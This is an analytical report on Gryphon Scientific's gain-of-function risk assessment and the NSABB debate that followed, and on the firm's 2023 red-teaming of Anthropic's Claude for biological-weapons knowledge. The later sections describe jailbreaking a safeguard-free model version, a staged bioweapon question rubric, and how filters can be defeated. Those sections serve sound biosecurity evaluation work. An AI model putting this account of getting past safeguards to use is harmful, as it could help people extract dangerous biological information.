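Klotz began with Gryphon's guess of three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.0015 per laboratory per year. He multiplied this by 0.03, Gryphon's ratio for laboratories that take the precautions used for SARS, and by 0.004, the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic. On these figures, ten laboratories working for ten years have about a 1 in 55,600 chance of starting a pandemic. Klotz assumed that the pandemic would infect a quarter of the world and kill 5% of those infected, causing about 90 million deaths.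 That gives an expected toll of about 16 deaths per laboratory per year. He argued that no ethics board would approve a human-subjects study with that expected toll.

Lipsitch calculated 54 deaths by the same method, in slides included in *Discussion of NSABB Preliminary Findings and Draft Recommendations* (Berns and Kanabrocki, 2016). Nearly all of the difference from Klotz's result comes from one input. Klotz used 0.03, while Lipsitch used 0.1, which matches Gryphon's ratio for pandemic influenza laboratories.

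Klotz suspected that the true toll was 50 times higher than his estimate, about 820 deaths a year, because one infected researcher could start a pandemic without a separate local outbreak first. But Gryphon's figure for the local outbreak step accounted for health monitoring and isolation of laboratory workers, so leaving out that step also leaves out the effect of those precautions.

Casagrande replied that the absolute estimates were the weakest part of the assessment and nobody should base policy on them. Charles Haas of Drexel University, who helped plan the National Academies symposium in March, was not satisfied. He says in the Academies' *Summing Up* (2016) that some accident data existed, though they were poor, and that Gryphon could have used them to put bounds on the risk.

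Haas has the stronger argument. The two estimated death tolls differ by a factor of three, but either is large enough to require a serious justification, and a ratio comparing two viruses can't show that. Both estimates are still uncertain, because nobody knew the death rate of the modified viruses and both men assumed it was 5%.

Inglesby, Jernigan and Lipsitch also disliked using the 1918 influenza virus as the standard of comparison. Inglesby said that experiments in which a release could start a deadly pandemic should not go ahead without extraordinary and unique benefits. Casagrande answered that the full report let readers choose any strain, and a board member asked Gryphon to put other comparisons in the summary. Subbarao's criticism had the most visible effect. Her information about immunity had led Gryphon to revise its marker by March, according to the National Academies' *Gain-of-Function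 Research* (2016).

At the March symposium, the risk analyst Tony Cox objected to the idea of such a standard. He called it "arbitrary coherence" to accept a risk because it is smaller than one that people already accept. Casagrande partly agreed. His slides describe the choice of any other strain as equally arbitrary, and he wanted the government to limit how risky research could be at each level of containment. Cox did not want a fixed limit either. He thought the acceptable risk depended on the benefits and the context, and that reviewers should look for ways to improve the balance between risks and benefits.

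### Accidents, human error and misuse

Klotz complained that Gryphon had ignored accident figures the CDC had compiled from laboratories handling controlled pathogens, and had not given sources for many of its numbers. He also doubted that the lack of known infections meant there had been none. A researcher who catches influenza at work may have no symptoms, or may assume the infection came from elsewhere. Lipsitch said that Gryphon's infection rates were 10 to 1,000 times lower than recent data from level 3 laboratories suggested.

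Casagrande told the January meeting that he had expected the analysis to support Lipsitch's view that most of the risk came from events outside containment areas. Instead, his team found that reports often confused incidents with infections. Many incidents had damaged public trust without making anyone ill. This is a good reason not to count accidents as infections, but it does not resolve Klotz's point about unrecognized infections.

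Lipsitch, Relman and Fouchier each criticized Gryphon's assumptions about containment. Gryphon assumed that workers became infected inside a high-containment laboratory, but Lipsitch pointed out that federal laboratories had recently sent live pathogens by mistake to laboratories that were not expecting them. Relman said that laboratories in other countries might not meet American standards, while Fouchier said that his own laboratory exceeded the usual requirements. They could all be right, because an estimate for a typical laboratory can understate the risk at some laboratories and overstate it at others. George Rudy, a member of a community advisory committee for laboratories in Frederick, Maryland, called the assessment an excellent generic starting point but wanted a separate one for each laboratory.

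Steve Eubank of Virginia Tech warned that Gryphon might have overstated or understated the risk by treating related events as independent. The National Research Council had found the same fault in the Kansas assessment.

Casagrande accepted much of this criticism in his March slides on the project's gaps and lessons. Data on human error were scarce, so he asked for at least as much investment in studying it in biology laboratories as in the nuclear, chemical and transportation industries. He also regretted that the project was restricted to influenza and coronaviruses, and that it drew a sharp line between seasonal and pandemic influenza, since old pandemic strains become seasonal ones.

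Gavin Huntley-Fenner, a human-factors consultant, told the symposium about a survey of 68 Belgian institutions in which 95% of incidents involved human error. That figure measures how often mistakes contribute to known incidents, but Gryphon's model required the rate at which people make mistakes.

On deliberate misuse, Relman disputed Gryphon's finding that new research on one of the two virus families would add little information risk. He argued that nobody can know the motives of every possible attacker and that people could misuse new combinations of published facts. Casagrande agreed that many of Relman's scenarios were possible but doubted that the new results would give an attacker much additional advantage.

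In March, several participants said that the remaining risk was low only because scientists had already published the critical information over the previous decade. On this view, Gryphon's reassuring result was evidence that the existing controls on publication had failed. Those making this argument included Piers Millett of the consultancy Biosecure, Megan Palmer of Stanford and Victoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with catastrophic risks.

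### Who judged the benefits

Lipsitch calculated that more than 80% of the people Gryphon interviewed about the benefits of research on potential pandemic pathogens either did such research or funded it. He thought their claims of unique benefits were exaggerated. Inglesby also said that the benefit section mainly reflected the opinions of the research's supporters, and he proposed a public forum with vaccine manufacturers and experts in disease surveillance.

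Casagrande replied that Gryphon had tried to interview people on both sides. Few scientists who used only alternative methods responded, which explains the imbalance but does not correct it. The imbalance matters most for claims that no other method would work, because the people who know a method best may also have the most to lose if it is replaced. On February 26, Meyer and Casagrande gave the board further interview material, some of it on the limitations of alternative approaches, but it came from the same 86 people.

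Lipsitch also challenged the benefits, saying that earlier and safer experiments had already identified the mutations found in the two bird flu studies, and that their value for predicting pandemics was unproven. Meyer said that the CDC used gain-of-function findings together with epidemiological and environmental data to assess new viruses. Others thought that Gryphon had undervalued the research. Subbarao said that the assessment understated the risk of not doing it, and John Steel of Emory University said that the assessment did not compare the risks of doing and not doing the research at all.

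Critics also objected that Gryphon had not quantified the benefits. Adam Finkel, a risk specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in March that analysts could express benefits in terms comparable to the risks, such as expected lives saved. Meyer was unsure that this would work for scientific knowledge, and noted that the risks are immediate while the benefits are in the future and uncertain. Finkel answered that economists have established ways to value future benefits.

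Casagrande thought that the harder problem was estimating the chance that a discovery would lead to any public health benefit. A simple version of the calculation is

Expected benefit = (probability that the work leads to a usable measure) × (lives the measure would save) × (discount for delay)

If the first number could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the answer varies a hundredfold, however carefully the economists choose the discount. Haas still thought analysts should try with whatever information they had. Gryphon's accident model is evidence for his view, since the firm accepted an even wider range for exhaust fan failure and carried it through the calculation. It could have treated the benefits the same way, which would at least have shown which assumptions mattered.

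### What the board used

The NSABB met on May 24, 2016, to finalize its recommendations. Its *Meeting Summary* (2016) lists four main sources for the working group's conclusions: Gryphon's assessment, Selgelid's ethical analysis, a review of existing policies, and the views of scientists and the public.

The assessment's influence is clearest in the finding that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needs additional oversight. Samuel Stanley, the board's chair, had told the March symposium that Gryphon's work helped the board separate the studies that raised significant concerns from the rest. The NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) defines the subset as research likely to produce a pathogen that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent. This resembles Gryphon's result for influenza, in which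 a modified virus exceeded the natural ones only if it combined the two properties. But Gryphon was not the only influence, since the working group had also heard repeatedly from others that "gain-of-function" was too broad a term.

Critics directly influenced the definition. The January draft had a third condition, concerning resistance to control measures or a greater ability to spread than existing strains. Relman, Inglesby and Lipsitch argued against requiring it. Lipsitch said it would have let the original bird flu experiments, which had started the controversy, escape the new oversight. The May draft required only the first two conditions.

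The working group also suggested that the government consider a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents, which addressed the lack of data that Gryphon and its critics had both described. It recommended that oversight cover privately funded research because existing rules left gaps, and it added a recommendation for an external advisory body after the March symposium.

The group proposed eight principles for funding decisions, and several were older than the assessment. A 2013 framework for certain bird flu research already required that the virus could arise naturally and that no safer method could answer the same question. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, who had led the other original bird flu experiment, told the January meeting that federal reviewers had used these two rules to refuse money for part of one of his projects. Gryphon's comparison of research methods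 could help reviewers apply the rule about safer methods.

The working group did not list experiments to ban or adopt the numerical limit on risk that Casagrande had wanted. It left reviewers to decide what "highly" transmissible meant and whether an experiment's benefits justified its risks.

Gryphon's staff raised their own objections on May 24 as members of the public. Casagrande said the draft did not fit well with the assessment's findings on one type of experiment. Ryan Ritterson said some researchers had stopped work because they could not tell whether the funding pause applied to them. Meyer wanted to exclude changes that would not make an already dangerous virus any worse.

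### Policy after 2016

The government lifted the pause in mid-December 2017 and issued guidance on funding decisions, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018). Under the accompanying framework, the Department of Health and Human Services had to review certain proposals before funding them. The framework used essentially the same two conditions as the NSABB, high transmissibility and high virulence, to identify the pathogens of concern.

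Imperiale and Casadevall, who had each served on the NSABB for nine years, wrote that scientists still did not agree on whether the value of some experiments justified the risks. Published estimates ranged from a near-zero probability of a serious accident to an expectation of one in the near future. Imperiale and Casadevall proposed basing the acceptable level of risk on the importance of the scientific question.

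In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that combined oversight of enhanced pandemic pathogens with oversight of other research that could be misused. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until they had done so. The order also called for a strategy for research without federal funding, a gap the NSABB had identified in 2016.

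### Gryphon's standing afterward

In 2016 both camps used material from Gryphon's assessment to support their own case, but this does not show that both trusted the firm or accepted it as an arbiter. Opponents of the research used the assessment's accident figures but rejected much of its account of the benefits. Klotz praised the firm's "high-level mathematical and analytic skills" and then used its numbers to argue for a ban. Fouchier, on the other side, pointed to the absence of recorded infections as a reason to regard the absolute risk as hypothetical.

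Gryphon kept its clients' confidence. Federal agencies, including an institute of NIH, continued to hire the firm, and Casagrande testified on biosafety before a House committee in 2023. It may have helped that the firm named its own weak points and changed its riskiest natural strain within about two months of Subbarao's criticism. But neither the contracts nor the testimony shows that its earlier critics had changed their minds.

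## Who proposed the testing of Claude

Anthropic proposed the testing, according to Rocco Casagrande. In his December 2023 statement to Senator Schumer's AI forum, he wrote that the company "originally approached us to red-team the models." No one appears to have disputed this. The quote covers only the first round of testing, so it does not show who suggested the later projects. The two organizations designed the tests together.

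### How far to trust Casagrande's account

Casagrande founded and chaired the firm, so he was in a good position to know which side approached the other, and he was writing within a year of the events. He mentioned the approach only in passing, to introduce the rubric, and his warnings to the senators did not depend on who made it.

The statement was a short prepared text. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) says the forum's organizers had asked for written statements of up to five pages in advance. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among the 15 participants listed in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office. He could easily have corrected a false claim about his company.

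Kaplan's *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. It describes Anthropic's safety research and gives bioweapons as an example of deliberate misuse, but does not mention Gryphon or the biology tests. Kaplan last checked several of his references on November 28, eight days before the forum, so he may well have finished writing before he could see Casagrande's submission.

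Casagrande had a commercial reason to present his firm as sought after. In the October 2023 slides for a US intelligence research agency, Gryphon Scientific advertised its experience with "corporations developing LLMs" (large language models) and invited readers to contact it about working together. The story that Anthropic had approached the firm first would help it attract such work. The story also suited Anthropic, because it made the company look careful. Anthropic therefore had little reason to correct the story if it was slightly wrong, so its silence is weak evidence that the story is right.

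Anthropic's own description of the project makes Casagrande's version more plausible but doesn't confirm it. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, a post dated July 26, 2023, calls the biology work "a test project" for a method that Anthropic wanted to repeat in many other fields. The company's earlier published red teaming had used crowdworkers, and it now wanted people with decades of experience in a subject, so it would have had to look for biologists. But Anthropic wrote the post after it had the results, when it is easy to make a project sound more planned than it was.

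Gryphon's history weakly supports the same conclusion. Government clients had set the questions for its largest earlier projects, but the firm also sought work on its own initiative, as the October slides show.

Even if Casagrande's sentence is entirely accurate, other people could have played a part in proposing the testing. Someone outside both organizations could have recommended Gryphon to Anthropic, or staff on the two sides could have talked informally before the company made its request, and "approached" would still be accurate.

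### The first public reports

Anthropic did not name its testers when it announced the results. The July post called them "top biosecurity experts." A day earlier, chief executive Dario Amodei had called them "world-class biosecurity experts" in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), submitted to a Senate subcommittee. Amodei did name the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, as one of the organizations developing tests of whether AI systems could escape human control. Neither he nor the company explained why the biosecurity experts were not named.

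Semafor appears to have been the first outlet to name Gryphon publicly as the tester, on November 15, 2023, sixteen weeks after Anthropic's post and three weeks before the Senate forum. *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that Anthropic had hired the firm to spend more than 150 hours red teaming Claude. It attributed this to the July post, which gives the 150-hour figure but does not name the firm. Semafor did not explain where it got the name. It had interviewed Casagrande, who said his team's evaluation of Claude and other models had left them concerned. Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings.

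Semafor's report is useful partly because Casagrande's statement to the senators did not mention Claude, only "the models" and frontier systems in general. But Semafor may have given Gryphon too much credit for the 150 hours. Anthropic had said it spent the time with biosecurity experts, without saying that they all worked for one firm.

In August 2024, Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic had hired Casagrande to test Claude. Its reporter Riley Griffin first heard about him from government officials who had seen him give a briefing near the White House. In Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), host David Gura said that one of Anthropic's founders had told Griffin about changes the company made to address weaknesses Casagrande's team had found. This account is second-hand and Gura did not name the founder, but it means that the evidence for the working relationship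 does not come only from Gryphon.

Neither news report shows who proposed the work. A company can be said to have "hired" a consultant whether the company or the consultant first suggested the project. Griffin called the hiring "the origin of this story," but that story was how Casagrande came to brief officials, and Griffin did not discuss what led to the contract.

So the reports support Casagrande that the job existed and on who the client was. His statement is the only direct evidence of who suggested it. The statement is good enough to accept, since he knew the facts and nothing contradicts him, but it is still one party's account.

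### When the work began

Casagrande wrote in 2023 that Gryphon had been working with developers of language models "since February of this year." He was referring to all the developers the firm had worked with, but he also wrote that Anthropic had approached the firm "originally." Anthropic was therefore probably the first of these clients, and its project probably started in February.

Anthropic's dates roughly agree. In its July 26 post, the company said the work had taken place over "the past six months," which, if exact, would put the start at January 26. A February 1 start would make the period about a week short of six months, and a February 28 start would make it slightly less than five. A start in early February therefore fits both accounts well, while a start late in the month would mean that Anthropic had rounded up by several weeks.

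Amodei also gave the figure of six months, both in his written testimony and in his sworn opening remarks, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He was speaking for the same company one day before it published the post, so his statements do not independently confirm the figure. He also used the phrase loosely later in the hearing, when he spoke of progress "over the last 6 months, since we've developed this method," referring to constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model to follow written principles. Kaplan dated the paper on that technique to December 15, 2022, more than seven months before the hearing. Anthropic's figure is therefore too imprecise to identify the week the testing started, or even the month with certainty.

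At the briefing near the White House, which Bloomberg dated to April 2023, Casagrande showed officials what a chatbot had told his team, so at least some of the testing had taken place by then. Together, the three accounts make February a reliable date for the start of the work. None of them gives a date for Anthropic's approach, which could have come days or months earlier.

### The later projects

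After the first tests, Gryphon "worked with Anthropic again," in Casagrande's words, to survey the kinds of biological misuse that Anthropic should train its models not to assist. Gryphon conducted the survey through workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts. Casagrande did not say who had suggested the survey, and "originally" in his earlier sentence applies only to the red teaming.

Either Anthropic or Gryphon could have proposed the survey. Anthropic wrote in July that it had finished the first project with more experiments and evaluations to run than it had started with, and it was recruiting a team to run them. Gryphon was advertising its experience in the field by October. Its staff would also have known better than most outsiders what the tests had left out, because they had worked on the first project. These facts suggest why each might have proposed the survey, but they don't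 show that either did.

It is also unclear who proposed Gryphon's work with other companies. Casagrande wrote that the firm was helping several developers create tests that they could run repeatedly on new models, and that he was glad the leading AI companies had "engaged us." This shows only that the developers were the clients.

Gryphon also collaborated with the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, on an experiment that compared people using a language model with people using only the internet. Casagrande described it as a RAND experiment that his team helped carry out, and did not mention Anthropic in connection with it. Anthropic had publicly called for comparisons of this kind in its July post, but that is not enough evidence that it commissioned this one.

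### Who designed the first tests

Anthropic asked for the red teaming, and Gryphon wrote the questions. Casagrande said his firm created the rubric in response to Anthropic's request. Gryphon's earlier work could therefore have affected what the models were asked, as well as how its staff marked the answers.

Anthropic helped Gryphon design the testing. Anthropic wrote that it and its outside experts began by defining "threat models" together, which meant deciding what kind of information would be dangerous, how someone might combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent a model's answers would have to be to matter. Anthropic also gave the experts special access. Gryphon later worked with the developers to compare current models with simulated older versions.

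The two accounts are compatible, since the two sides could have agreed on what counts as dangerous and then left one of them to write the questions. But Anthropic also wrote that "we developed quantitative evaluations of model capabilities," and it is unclear whether "we" included the outside experts. Gryphon's rubric may have been the basis for those evaluations, or Anthropic's engineers may have built some of them separately.

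### The missing details

No public document identifies who at Anthropic contacted Gryphon or who at Gryphon they spoke to. None mentions a go-between or says whether Anthropic considered other firms.

The price is also unknown. NIH's award for the 2015 assessment was public, but a contract between two private companies usually is not. The only published measure of the project's size is the 150 hours over six months. The cost cannot be calculated from that figure because Anthropic did not say whether two experts working together for an hour counted as one hour or two, and the total may leave out time Gryphon's staff spent writing questions and marking answers.

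The contract terms might explain some of what Gryphon and Anthropic have not disclosed. They would show who owned the rubric, what Gryphon could publish, and whether it needed Anthropic's permission to brief officials. Casagrande told the senators that he was giving a high-level summary of "what can be shared publicly," and Anthropic called the details of the findings "highly sensitive." A confidentiality clause could explain that caution, but so could reluctance to publish material that could help an attacker.

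Neither company has publicly explained why Anthropic chose Gryphon. In its July post, Anthropic said such testing requires specialists with decades of experience who work for trusted outside organizations that can protect sensitive information. Gryphon matched that description, but other biosecurity contractors could have made much the same case.

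## How Gryphon tested Claude in 2023 and what it found

Anthropic gave its outside biosecurity experts a non-public version of Claude, which they used through a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that ran on the public product. The company described the project again in October 2023 in *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic. It wrote that it had taught the experts to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to answer questions it would normally refuse.

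The testers wanted to find out what Claude knew, and a refusal hides that. The problem has grown since. In 2026 SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks, reported that two leading models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its tests. A model that refuses 60% of the questions and gets 80% of the others right scores 32% if refusals count as wrong answers, though it may know far more. Removing the safeguards avoids this problem, but the results then don't show what an ordinary user could have obtained from the model.

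Neither Anthropic nor Casagrande named the version of Claude the experts tested. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing, linked the work to Claude 2, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Anthropic launched Claude 2 in the United States that month, but the testing had started around February, so the experts probably used an earlier or unfinished version for at least part of it.

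Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with the experts over about six months. It thought such work needed at least 100 hours, partly because specialists first have to learn how to question a model. Semafor credited all of these hours to Gryphon, but Gryphon's actual share is uncertain.

### The rubric

In its October account, Anthropic divided its method into three steps. First, the company and the experts add "diagnostic tasks" to their threat models, which show whether a model could help someone overcome the barriers to causing harm. The experts then question the model at length. Finally, the company uses what they learn to build safeguards and tests it can rerun on later models.

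Gryphon took questions for this process from its rubric. Casagrande said the rubric had several dozen, each aimed at a critical gap in knowledge on the path to a biological weapon. He listed seven subjects, from the choice of a biological agent to its effects.

The rubric covered every stage because an attacker who can complete one but not the next has no weapon. Anthropic likewise wrote that one alarming answer was not enough to cause harm, and that an attacker would usually need many accurate pieces of information. If the testers had asked only about the most frightening subject, they could have gotten disturbing answers from a model that was useless for the other stages.

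Testing many stages makes the results harder to summarize because some stages are more difficult than others. A model could do well on six stages that anyone could complete, fail on the one that stops almost everyone, and still have a high average score. Casagrande described to the senators how the models might help people with different amounts of training, rather than giving an average.

Someone also had to judge whether each answer was accurate, detailed and useful. Blumenthal told the July hearing that another company had apparently used graduate students for this kind of testing, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei declined to criticize other companies, but said that in biology the key had been having world experts and to "zero in on a few things." He also warned that testers can trust a method and later find that it was misleading, so he wanted any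 rules on testing to be easy to change.

### Why Gryphon repeated each question

A chatbot generates text partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Gryphon therefore asked each question at least ten times. A rubric of 40 questions would produce at least 400 answers to mark.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. A tester who asks once will probably see a wrong answer and may conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. If the tester asks ten times, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%.

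The model is still a poor source of advice. A typical user who asks ten times gets about three right answers and seven wrong ones, all in the same confident tone, and gains little without being able to tell which are right. Specialists, who need the help least, may recognize the right answer at once.

The difficulty increases when a plan has several steps. If a model answers questions on each of seven steps correctly half the time, its chance of getting all seven right on one try is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. To have an even chance, it would need to be correct about 91% of the time on each step. The threat models therefore had to include a required level of accuracy.

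The 0.8% is an illustration, not an estimate of the risk in 2023. It assumes that the user needs the model for all seven steps. A user who needed help with only two would get correct answers to both a quarter of the time. The figure also assumes that getting one step right doesn't make the model more likely to get the next one right. If a model tends to get related steps right together, its chance of getting all seven right is higher than 0.8%.

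Ten tries also give only a rough estimate of a model's reliability. At 95% confidence, a model that answers correctly all ten times could have a true success rate as low as 74%, and one that answers wrongly all ten times could have a rate as high as 26%. Gryphon could use ten tries to separate questions that a model hardly ever answered correctly from those it nearly always did, but not to tell a rate of 80% from one of 95%.

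### What the models could answer

Casagrande reported that the models often made mistakes or invented answers. They still answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical questions nearly every time. He said they could provide useful, accurate and detailed information at every stage.

Answering a question correctly "at least sometimes" is a low bar, because a model that was wrong 70% of the time on every question would still be expected to answer 97% of them correctly at least once in ten tries. It is more serious that Claude answered some critical questions correctly nearly every time, because a user would not have to recognize the right answer among many wrong ones. Casagrande did not say how many questions Claude answered this reliably, or whether they concerned stages where would-be attackers usually fail.

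He thought the models could help experienced scientists with parts of the path their training does not cover, and help people with less training with earlier decisions and failed laboratory procedures. One member of his team had completed a postdoctoral fellowship in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and found that the models could troubleshoot common problems with that virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

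That judgment is informed, but it comes from one person and concerns one virus. Later measurements suggest that it did not hold for virology in general, at least by a stricter standard. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, compared models with leading virologists answering questions in their own specialties. According to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Claude still scored below these experts around March 2024. Both results could be right, since solving common problems with a single virus is easier than matching leading specialists on a broad test.

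The main objection to findings like Gryphon's is that knowledge is different from hands-on skill. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programs, told Semafor that AI could not replicate what people learn by working in a laboratory. Casagrande does not appear to have answered her directly. His finding on troubleshooting comes closest, since working out why an experiment failed is part of what people learn in a laboratory. But his team tested only what the models could put into words, so much of her objection remains unanswered.

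### The test of older versions

Gryphon also tested versions of the models that simulated those available several months or a year earlier. Casagrande did not explain how the developers produced these versions, which could have been smaller models or copies saved earlier in training. He wrote that his team worked with "the developers," in the plural, so the test may have covered other companies' models as well as Claude.

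The testing involved "more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times," and older versions of Claude were significantly less able to answer them. The quotation could mean that Gryphon asked each question 10,000 times or that it collected 10,000 answers in total. With 13 questions, that would be at least 130,000 answers in the first case and about 770 per question in the second, or fewer per version if the total covers several versions.

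The difference matters less than it seems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions that the testers could have asked. The uncertainty in a model's average score, expressed as a standard error, is then

standard error = √[(V + W/K) / n]

where n is the number of questions, K is the number of tries per question, V measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and W measures the randomness in a single answer. More tries reduce only W/K. In Miller's example, in which questions are spread evenly from impossible to certain, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Applied to 13 questions, the formula gives the figures in the last column below. The middle column is for a single question that the model answers correctly half the time.

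| Tries per question | Standard error for one question | Standard error for the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 percentage points | 8.8 percentage points |
| About 770 | 1.8 percentage points | 8.0 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 percentage points | 8.0 percentage points |

On either reading, Gryphon could measure very precisely how a version of Claude did on those particular questions. It could learn about as much on one reading as on the other about how well that version knew the subject as a whole, and it would have needed more questions to learn more.

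Asking every version the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. If two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between them falls from about 11 percentage points to 8, and a gap of more than about 16 points would be hard to attribute to the choice of questions. Casagrande did not publish the size of the gap or explain how Gryphon picked this subset from the several dozen questions in the rubric. If the team chose questions that the newest model answered well, the older versions would look worse by comparison than they were.

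Software probably marked the answers. A person marking 130,000 answers in 150 hours would have about four seconds for each. Even 10,000 answers at a minute each would take 167 hours, more than the published time for the whole first project. Anthropic had said that one of its aims was to turn expert knowledge into automated tests, but neither Anthropic nor Gryphon has said how often such software agreed with the specialists.

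### Whether the errors faded

Casagrande inferred from this test that the next generation of models, which he thought might appear as soon as 2024, would make fewer of the mistakes his team had seen. He told the senators that if he had done the study a year earlier, he would probably have concluded that the risk was low because the models did not understand scientific concepts. He added that models that could truly help someone misuse biology might already be available a year after the study.

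This concern is reasonable because gains in accuracy on each step of a plan compound. If a model's accuracy on each of seven steps rises from 50% to 90%, the chance that it gets all of them right on one try rises from 0.8% to 48%. A model can therefore go from nearly useless to useful for a long plan without any single answer improving dramatically. But the inference also assumes that progress will continue and that it will remove the errors that would make a plan fail, and a comparison with older models cannot establish either.

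Anthropic reported in March 2025 that within a year Claude had gone from scoring below leading virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test to comfortably outscoring them. By 2026, SecureBio had more than three years of results on models from nine companies. It concluded that the leading models had passed its human-expert baselines and were still improving.

Claude got better at answering questions, but this did not immediately make its plans reliable. In the March 2025 report, some of Anthropic's outside experts found that the models knew more about certain subjects, while others thought they still made too many critical mistakes for an attack to succeed from start to finish. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps. Casagrande was right that the models would improve, but the earliest date he gave was too early for that kind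 of help, at least for Claude.

The frequent mistakes that Gryphon saw in 2023 do not by themselves show that the models lacked expert knowledge. Gryphon published no score for human experts on its rubric to compare with the models' results. On a newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, SecureBio reported that a score of 31% was higher than the median expert's, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), although the experts had answered questions chosen to suit their own fields. A model that gets two-thirds of such questions wrong may therefore still know as much as a specialist.

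### Anthropic's account of the results

Anthropic agreed that the models could sometimes give sophisticated, accurate and detailed answers at an expert level. It said they did so infrequently in most of the areas the experts studied, but frequently in others. It also found signs that larger models were more capable. This fits Gryphon's comparison with older versions, though a newer model isn't necessarily larger.

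Anthropic sounded less alarmed than Casagrande about the models of the day. It thought a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone and do some tasks that would otherwise be impossible, but it called both effects "likely small today." Amodei told the Senate that the models could fill in some of the harder steps "incompletely and unreliably." Five months later, Casagrande wrote that they could help at every stage.

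Much of this difference arises because the two men were counting different things. Amodei was discussing steps that require knowledge absent from Google and textbooks, while Casagrande was discussing the whole path, which presumably includes easier steps. Casagrande also counted information that the models could provide but did not provide every time. Both descriptions could be true of the same model, but the senators would still have come away from Casagrande's statement thinking the models could already do more.

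Anthropic worried that serious risks could arrive within two to three years. Amodei called this a straightforward extrapolation. He said the number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five each year, the speed of the chips was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the training methods was doubling every year. Multiplying these rates gives growth in a model's effective computing power of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years.

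These figures make rapid progress plausible, but they do not show how much computing power a model needs to answer a given biology question reliably. The published forecast is therefore based on the trend in computing, the reported improvement in models as they get larger, and the experts' judgment of how much the models still had to improve. At the hearing, Amodei urged Congress to have restrictions in place by 2025 or 2026 and said there was some chance they would be necessary in 2024.

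In July, Anthropic had written that unmitigated models could speed up an attacker's work, but that the effect was probably small at the time. By October, in the Frontier Model Forum document, it made the claim about "future generations" of models instead, and compared them with existing tools such as search engines. It did not explain the change, and it kept its estimate of two to three years. It also described red teaming as "more art than science," which is a reason not to read the results too precisely.

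The forecast has held up fairly well. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published just over two years after the July post, explained why the company had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons. It added the protections as a precaution, without having determined that the model could give such help. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) puts the number of cases at five. These cases make misuse a practical concern, but their number does not measure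 how much the model could have helped.

### Changes to Claude

The tests led Anthropic to change how it trained Claude. It used constitutional AI to help the model distinguish harmful uses of biology from harmless ones, because a model that refused to discuss microbes would be useless to students and doctors. The company reported that such straightforward changes "meaningfully" reduced harmful outputs.

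Anthropic also added filters that used classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. The filters were meant to make it harder to collect the many pieces of expert-level information an attack would require. By July 2023, Anthropic had put both measures into its public model, along with systems to identify and stop users who broke its rules.

An imperfect filter can still make a long plan much harder, but by less than it would if each request succeeded or failed independently. If the filter independently let through one harmful request in five, the chance that seven requests in a row would all succeed would be 0.2^7, or about 1 in 78,000. But a person who finds a weakness in a filter can often use it again, in which case the seventh request may be no harder than the first. The National Research Council had criticized the 2012 Kansas assessment for a similar assumption of independence.

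Anthropic published no figures from before and after these changes, so outsiders cannot tell how large a reduction it meant by "meaningfully". It also did not say whether the experts from the first round tried to defeat the new safeguards. The measures protected only Anthropic's own models. The company expected that, without new safeguards, people could adapt openly available models for harmful purposes once those models became capable enough. Amodei also warned that someone could steal a model or build one from scratch.

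### What outsiders cannot check

Gryphon and Anthropic had good reason to withhold the questions and answers. The rubric identified gaps in knowledge that stop people from making a weapon, and correct answers would have helped fill them. Anthropic shared more details in closed briefings for government officials and private research institutes, and Amodei offered further briefings to interested senators. A briefing lets attendees question the presenters but doesn't let them repeat the test.

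Other specialists therefore can't tell whether the questions were difficult, whether the answers were already in a standard textbook, or how much detail an answer needed before Gryphon called it useful. Two biologists may disagree about an answer that is mostly right but leaves out something essential, and Gryphon did not publish how often its own markers disagreed. Generous marking would have made the models look more dangerous than they were, and strict marking would have made them look less dangerous.

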